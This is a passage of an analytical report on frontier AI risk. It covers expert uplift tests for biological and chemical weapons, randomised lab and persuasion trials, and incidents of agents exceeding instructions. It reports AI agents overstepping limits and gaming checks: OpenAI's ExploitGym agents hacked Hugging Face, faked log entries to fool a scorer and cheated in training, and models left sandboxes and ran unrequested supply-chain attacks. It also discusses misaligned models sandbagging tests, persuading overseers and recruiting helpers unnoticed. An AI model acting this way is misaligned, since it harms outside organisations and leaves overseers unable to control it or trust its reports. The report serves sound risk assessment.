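Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5, and then Mythos 5.1 in September, as CB-1 but not CB-2. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, biology experts gave a median rating of 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 thought Mythos 5.1 was no better or slightly worse. Two of the three chemists rated it level with Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. According to Anthropic, no expert had yet rated any of its models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

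The experts called Mythos 5.1 very reliable for reviewing literature and very strong at high-level planning and logistics. It rarely produced novel ideas, and it tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten. It also began with optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until a user objected, then readily changed the plan. Users caught these mistakes only if they knew enough to object, and otherwise carried them forward.

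Anthropic attributes part of this to the version it tested. To avoid refusals, the testers mostly used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training against harmful requests. That version may be worse at judging its own certainty.

Another exercise used a defensive problem instead of a weapon. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

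The specialist teams scored slightly higher because they noticed technical problems, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. However, the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

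This result comes closest to what CB-2 describes, a team managing without a specialist. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. But with five teams, one unusually good or bad team could change the outcome. Every team worked with the model, so the exercise cannot show how much of the generalists' success was due to it.

Anthropic's science fellows had less success when they tried to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a lot to the design, but graders found the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical details. The fellows also had to use their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

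When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, it listed four weaknesses: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration on technical matters, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Only the first concerns originality. The other three are failures of judgement, and they resemble the faults of the AI research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. A later model could therefore get much closer to CB-2 by becoming more reliable, even if it were no more inventive.

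### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic assessed its autumn models using graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each new system card in his newsletter, quotes the main findings for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

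The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the graders' estimate comes to 120 hours of work, seven and a half times the 16 hours. "Impossible" here means impossible within that time, and a team with three weeks might have managed. The gain is in speed, as one would expect from a system that is good at synthesis. Speed can still matter to an attacker, because other people have less chance to notice a project that takes days than one that takes months.

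The reports were of low quality, and none in this series of tests had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work with little bearing on the problem and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A model that cannot tell a new idea from a familiar one will waste its users' time on ideas others have already tried. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that expertise still made a difference.

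Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed. Between April and November, the estimates of time saved went up, but the verdict stayed the same and the complaints about the models' judgement hardly changed.

### Doubts about the method

Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides on "vibes". Independent reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 also agreed that it probably falls short of CB-2, but were unhappy with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

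They pointed out that the decision rests mainly on the opinions of a few people, perhaps fewer than ten. For example, if the two favourable ratings from the three chemists were 3s, the median was 3 and the mean was 2, but replacing one of those two chemists with another sceptic would have lowered the median to 0. Small panels are better at showing that a model has no obvious and dramatic ability than at measuring a modest difference between models.

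Anthropic partly conceded the point about subjective grading in April, when it acknowledged that Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objectively scored tests that they could no longer measure its limits, which left more to human judgement. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on virology questions on which human experts averaged 0.22. High scores on such tests evidently do not mean that a model can plan well. Anthropic also intends to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

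Expert exercises are slow as well as subjective. They take days to run and more time to grade, while developers now release new models every few weeks. The reviewers wanted automated tests aimed at the real obstacles to making a weapon, and noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since at least May.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not tested the model hard enough. In the RNA task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens, costing at most $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. More computing often helps on hard problems, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures suggest, so a larger budget might have produced a better score. The teams using Mythos 5.2 also had trouble with the software around the model. A determined group could spend months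 fixing such problems.

The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an outside check. Anthropic had given METR access to Mythos 5.1 to assess the risks from automated AI research, but disclosed no similar arrangement for biology and chemistry. It used outside experts as testers, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise. In April it gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests that covered biological and chemical risks. But Anthropic itself interpreted the evidence these people supplied. The reviewers suggested letting an outside body see the unpublished data, ask questions and publish its own conclusion. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had described such an arrangement when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

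Mowshowitz mainly objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would put a model over the threshold. He worries that each new model will look acceptable because it is only slightly better than the last, and that the tests may not show in advance when a model will overcome its weaknesses.

In April, Anthropic said it would see a sign of possible CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a model a 4. On a panel of 15, that would mean five experts, and Mythos Preview got no 4s. The rule is clear enough to check, but it covers only one of the tests and cannot be applied to the working-day estimates or the ten-point feasibility scores, which now supply much of the evidence.

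None of the critics thinks that a current Claude model has crossed CB-2, and the experts' ratings were well below the April criterion, so the conclusion is probably right for now. The criticisms would matter much more for a model close to the threshold, because the result could then depend on a few ratings.

### What a model would need on its own

Unlike the models in these tests, a misaligned model would have a harmful aim of its own.

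A misaligned model would have the same knowledge as the models that developers tested. The helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, are a good guide to what it could do, because training a model to refuse other people's requests might not restrain one that was pursuing an aim of its own. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone were about as good as those that biologists wrote with its help, so the biologists added little to the written protocols.

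A model acting alone, however, would have nobody to correct it. The experts in these tests got better plans partly because they recognised mistakes. A model could ask another copy of itself to criticise its plan, and Mythos 5.1 did revise its plans when users challenged them. But accurate criticism from AI reviewers did little to help the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

The physical work would be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic lists hands-on laboratory skill and the difficulty of obtaining materials among the things its tests cannot easily measure. A human attacker can try to learn the skill and buy the materials. A model would have to hire people, deceive them or control laboratory equipment, and keep its purpose secret from everyone involved, including suppliers and technicians who might ask what the work was for. Misuse classifiers might also detect the model's own written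 plans, although their designers had human users in mind.

Like the mathematical results, these tests provide almost no evidence about propensity. Anthropic assesses misalignment separately, and in 2026 it raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low. A misaligned model could also undermine the tests by doing badly on purpose. Anthropic found no sign of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But according to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested.

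The second route to OpenAI's Critical level is the threshold in the table closest to what a misaligned model would need, because it describes a model that can complete the whole process without human help. A model with that ability could use a weapon that people invented decades ago, so a lack of original ideas would not make it safe. The risk would depend heavily on how many laboratories let AI systems run their equipment and order their supplies.

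## Independent randomised trials of AI help and AI persuasion

Developers' tests of whether models can help with dangerous biology mostly assess written plans. Randomised trials can show what happens when people act on a model's advice in a laboratory, or when a model tries to change what people think and do.

### Eight weeks at the bench

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum,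 a body set up by AI developers, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial involved a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

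The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and Hong and colleagues quote its forecasts as 12% and 27%. A trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing, from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%, only about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs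 from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

The rest of the data lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, more of the AI group had completed 21 of them. They also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, the interval's upper limit makes a tenfold effect from mid-2025 models very unlikely.

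### Unwritten skill and wrong advice

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The usual explanation for the gap between that score and the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people do not or cannot write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera counts muscle memory and sense memory as part of this skill, and argues that laboratory workers learn it from mentors and not from reading. A manual can tell a beginner to keep a sample sterile, but it is much harder to describe what healthy cells look like or how to move a pipette without contaminating anything.

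Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what to do with your hands. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

But growing cells, the task that should have depended most on tacit skill, turned out to be the easier one. More than half the internet group managed it, although the team had expected beginners to find it hard because sterile technique and judging cells by eye traditionally require a mentor. Revill and Jefferson, writing about biological weapons programmes, argue that information technology has already weakened parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier.

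A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models' advice was part of the problem. It examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to join. This requires only comparing sequences on a screen, so a model should be good at it.

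| AI group, DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because they had asked for the right pieces, though often along with several wrong ones. Only 21% of them succeeded at the bench, compared with 41% of the 29 people who had the right pieces and method on the new count. The higher figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do with a sound plan, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, 17 of the 29 failed, so hands-on skill was an obstacle too.

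The two obstacles may not last equally long. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. With better advice, more people would reach the point where they only had to learn how to handle a pipette, which the advice would not teach them.

As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small exercise in which novices planned the reconstruction of a known virus with either the company's new model or a competitor's. Reflection concedes that the study is not statistically significant but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which is more than a small sample can show. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials.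 In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a senior member of the Active Site team recommends running a new trial every six months, and adds that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. A real project would be harder than Active Site's trial because it would involve buying materials and setting up a laboratory, but easier because people could study at home, which the trial barred. Trials of people who already have laboratory training would be harder to design but more informative about the attackers who worry developers most.

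When the whole task happens on a screen, AI helps beginners much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed both experts and novices who had only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the effect at 4.16 times the accuracy across eight sets of tasks. The novices still did worse than the models did alone, so they were not making full use of the help.

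### Changing minds with facts

AI persuasion by text also uses only words, and the trials of it are far larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and the researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

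The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. Some were to use a technique from earlier research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than a point.

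The number of fact-checkable claims explained much of the difference. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation across all the versions the team tested. Part of that link could not be causal, since versions that made more claims may have differed in other ways.

Arguing like this is a form of research synthesis. Suppose someone opposes a new bus lane because they think it will hurt local shops. A model can reply within a second with sales figures from streets that already have one, a survey of how shoppers travel and an answer to concerns about deliveries. Other people collected these facts. The model selects the relevant ones, orders them and fits them to what the person has just said, without needing a new idea.

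The synthesis is often careless, though. Fact-checking software, which the team compared with professional checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy fell when the models were pushed hardest to persuade. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. Lying does not seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model made more false claims when the researchers told it to make things up but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to become more common as the models make more claims, and the listeners mostly did not challenge them.

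### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI with skilled people, which the 2025 experiments had not done. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. The skilled people included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The skilled people also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations aimed at persuading someone in their careers.

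| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote more and made 54% more claims, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

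The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When it had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore came from using far more existing material in a single conversation, which is the ability that people who worry about synthesis have in mind. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, it is unclear which matters more.

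In the last experiment, people got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6p, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

Both results come from typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers may do better in person, and the debaters could not paste in prepared notes. These conditions favour the AI, but they also resemble how most people would encounter one.

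### From an opinion to an accomplice

To get people to act for it, an AI would have to do more than change their answers on a questionnaire. It might have to persuade them to work for months, make personal sacrifices and keep the work secret. The persuasion trials test parts of this, with mixed results.

The effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the opinion experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among the 2,782 respondents who had rated issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the donation experiment got another £1, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than the others. But a month after one of the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect had remained. A single conversation evidently does not recruit anyone for long,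 but many chatbot users come back every day, and no trial has yet shown whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect.

Getting people to do something also seems to work differently from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it was among the best for changing opinions. The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The models mainly influenced people who already agreed with the cause.

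This weakens the case that an AI's command of facts lets it influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence that an AI would need new ideas, because the researchers took all eight strategies from published work, including getting people to plan when they will act and building up from small commitments. The most effective version could choose from all eight.

Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. Someone who would do that, or give away 21p of a bonus they had just received, may still refuse to lie to an employer. The trials therefore support the sceptics who think an AI could easily get small favours but would struggle to organise them to take control of a country. They provide little evidence about an AI that people already love and trust, as some users did GPT-4o, because participants had no existing relationship with the AI they talked to.

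A model does not need to persuade the average person, though. It could approach many people and keep the few who agree. Suppose it contacts 100,000 people and one in a thousand does the favour, which gives it 100 helpers. If each person contacted has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming suspicious and alerting somebody, the chance that nobody does is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If each person's chance is one in a million, the chance that nobody does is about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why recruiting at scale is far safer for the model when its requests look innocent.

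### Acting through other people

Synthesis seems to make the most difference in tasks done entirely with words, and the least in delicate manual work. The two sets of trials support this only loosely. The laboratory trial used mid-2025 models and compared AI with the internet, while the later persuasion experiments used newer models and compared AI with a neutral chat. The AI also did the persuading itself, but in the laboratory it relied on beginners who did not know what to ask, so some of the gap between the trials may come from their inexperience and not from the physical work.

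Mistakes also matter more in laboratory work than in persuasion. If a participant joins the wrong pieces of DNA, the experiment fails, however confident the advice sounded. In the 2026 conversations, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people barely noticed the errors. A system that combines existing knowledge quickly but gets a fair amount of it wrong can therefore be very persuasive even if it teaches laboratory work poorly.

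The laboratory result offers some reassurance that a model pursuing its own aims would struggle to talk an untrained follower through making a weapon. But a model with money could hire a trained technician, who already has the skill the novices lacked. It might not have to persuade the technician of anything, since people routinely do paid work for strangers. However, a trained technician is more likely to recognise a dangerous procedure, and the more the model splits the work between people to hide its purpose, the more practical judgement it has to supply itself. Nobody has run a trial of this arrangement, which is closer to the alignment risk than a novice working alone in a laboratory.

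None of these trials measures propensity, because the researchers told the models whom to help and what to argue for. They do suggest that a misaligned model might benefit most from persuading the people who oversee it, such as the AI auditors whom Hackenburg and colleagues mention. Supervisors already read the model's long, rapid, fact-filled messages all day and decide how much access it gets, whereas to influence the public it would have to get strangers to talk to it for a quarter of an hour. Supervisors also know more about their subject than a member of the public does, which may protect them a little. In the opinion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a fair amount about the issue, compared with 7.0 among people who knew less. Unlike the participants, supervisors can also look up a claim before they act on it, if they have the time.

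## Incidents and simulations in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In the persuasion and laboratory trials, researchers gave the models their aims. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs it from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It was published in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

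### How the attack began

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the internet, and to use only the flaw specified in its instructions.

The benchmark's creators say that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution, because some flaws do not allow an attack. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets kept looking for other ways to pass. On 8 July one of them worked out that it could leave messages for other agents in some shared internal software, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the software as a message board. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July about 1,200 agents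 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The practice had started two months earlier, during training. An agent that needed a protein database file but could not reach it left a note asking any other agent that found a copy to upload it. Other agents came across notes like this and began to write their own.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed online. The next day the agents took control of one of the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until a week later.

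### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had a method of cheating within four hours that gave them the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would check how they got their answers and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues about it. This explanation fits the records better than OpenAI's, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. However, the agents also downloaded private benchmark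 files, and different agents may have had different reasons.

OpenAI had not used the check that the agents were trying to fool, so they could have submitted their first answers and got full marks. Hundreds of agents worked for days, and attacked an outside company, because of a wrong inference from a published paper. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also too quick to settle on a conclusion. Poor judgement led to bad papers in that experiment but to a break-in at OpenAI, so it does not reliably make agents safe.

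Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. One of the company's employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. But the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage took part. The attack is therefore a case of alignment risk.

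### A thousand agents working together

One agent with an unusually large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Others sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing but would produce information for everyone else. The agents also developed conventions for claiming work, vetoing plans and telling others to stop. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

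Sceptics about AI takeover point out that it would need many AI systems to coordinate. In the July attack, agents coordinated on a small scale without any person arranging it, but the conditions were favourable. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. All were trying to pass the same benchmark. Even so, they got into conflicts, and within the period of the investigation they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Models from rival companies, working for different customers, would have less reason to help each other.

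At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In the cases they saw, the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people.

Those findings have an unusual weakness. The records were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they are not confident they would have caught one.

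### Familiar methods and many attempts

OpenAI's report describes several flaws that the agents discovered themselves, in its own internal software and in Hugging Face's. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the attack very sophisticated and noted that the company behind one of the compromised products credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in it. The agents were therefore doing more than looking up published attacks.

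Finding a new flaw does not usually take a new idea, however, just as a bridge inspector can discover an unknown crack by following the manual. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written in July for network defenders, describes the techniques as mundane and only the autonomy as new. It also advises readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborates it. The independent investigation has since corroborated the account of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's fuller report supports the SANS assessment of the techniques, saying that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make attackers much more capable.

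OpenAI calls one part of the attack creative because the agents combined public tools in unexpected ways. That makes it a borderline case of novel research, like Swanson's fish-oil argument. It was not conceptually novel, because security staff could reconstruct it and explain it to other specialists within weeks.

In a separate episode on 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems gained full control of the machine they were on through synthesis alone. They identified a flaw that was already public, retrieved the published attack for it, and adapted the attack to that machine.

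The agents were formidable because they could try so many things. According to Fortune, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. It concluded that agents let an attacker explore more routes and replace a failed one sooner.

An attack can survive so many failures only if defenders rarely react to them. Suppose that half of the actions failed, and that each failure had one chance in a thousand of prompting somebody to stop the attack. The agents would then have had about one chance in 6,700 of getting through all the failures without being stopped. Their real failures must therefore have attracted much less attention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym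 run using the shared software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

### Rediscovering known flaws

A benchmark from Anthropic roughly measures what a model can do with existing security knowledge. It consists of 1,829 vulnerabilities that people had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

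People had already found all of these flaws, so a model can score well without any new idea about what a flaw looks like. A model that scores well is still powerful. Many organisations take months to install a fix and some never do, so an attacker who can find nine out of ten known flaws does not need to invent an attack.

The benchmark is limited evidence of danger. Help Net Security does not report how many of the flaws became public before the model's training ended, so Mythos 5.2 may have read about some of them. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack, and defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser.

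### Other breaches and simulated attacks

There have been other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic had not released, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

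Criminals were spreading malicious packages long before AI could write them, so that part of the Anthropic case was an old kind of attack. The number of affected systems does not show whether any other step was new. The faulty set-up makes it harder to judge how inclined the model is to exceed its instructions, because mistaking a real company for part of an exercise is different from knowingly going beyond a task, as the OpenAI agents did.

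The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber tests. That is about one for every six runs, although a single run could account for several. The count doesn't measure whether the agents did anything original, because an agent can break a rule with an ordinary command.

AISI also uses a simulated 32-step attack on a network. The simulation's builders must know at least one route through it, so an agent can finish without inventing anything. The difficulty is getting every step right. If an agent has one attempt at each step and gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete all 32 about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%.

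A simulation that AISI reported in September is closer to alignment risk. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The task did not call for a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, but the model completed one on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

The newer model was therefore more than four times as likely to complete an attack that nobody had requested. The two percentages don't show whether Sol tried as often as Astra but failed more, which would be a difference in capability, or tried less often, which would make propensity part of the difference. They also don't show that Astra used a new method, and supply-chain attacks are a well-known type.

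Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. None of this requires hacking, and an office worker could do any of it with skills the job already requires. Because the researchers designed these situations as experiments, the results show that the models are capable of such behaviour but not how common it is in ordinary use.

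### How much the test conditions explain

People who find these incidents less alarming point first to the faulty tests. In the OpenAI case, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model has ever solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's customers can buy.

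OpenAI had also switched off or left out the protections it uses in its products. After the attack, it designed its own test of some of these protections. From preliminary experiments, it estimated that its usual product software and instructions reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100 or more.

The damage was also limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

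These are good reasons not to assume that a chatbot with its normal safeguards will start attacking companies. They are less reassuring about developers' own use of their newest models, which they run before anyone else has access, often with fewer restrictions. Impossible tasks also occur outside ExploitGym. A fault in training gave one to the agent with the missing protein file, and OpenAI says it cannot catch every such fault at the scale on which it trains.

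Training also rewarded some of the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind the attack. The tendency to cheat therefore came from ordinary training rewards, which developers can try to remove but can also recreate by accident.

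The agents had administrator-level access to much of the company's infrastructure. They did little damage partly because they used that access to look for information about a test. Agents with another aim could have done much more damage with it. But the access was limited to one company's computers, and nothing in the incident suggests that the agents could have kept it once people noticed.

Schneier asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. The worm could only repeat the methods its author had programmed, whereas the agents changed methods when one failed. The comparison supports both sides of the argument about originality, because software has been able to cause widespread disruption without originality for decades, but people recovered from it.

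### Less overstepping from a more capable model

Anthropic tested how often its models leave a sandbox when they have a reason to, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could not be solved from inside. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside resources |
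|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, yet on this test it overstepped less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. A risk estimate based on capability alone would have predicted the opposite.

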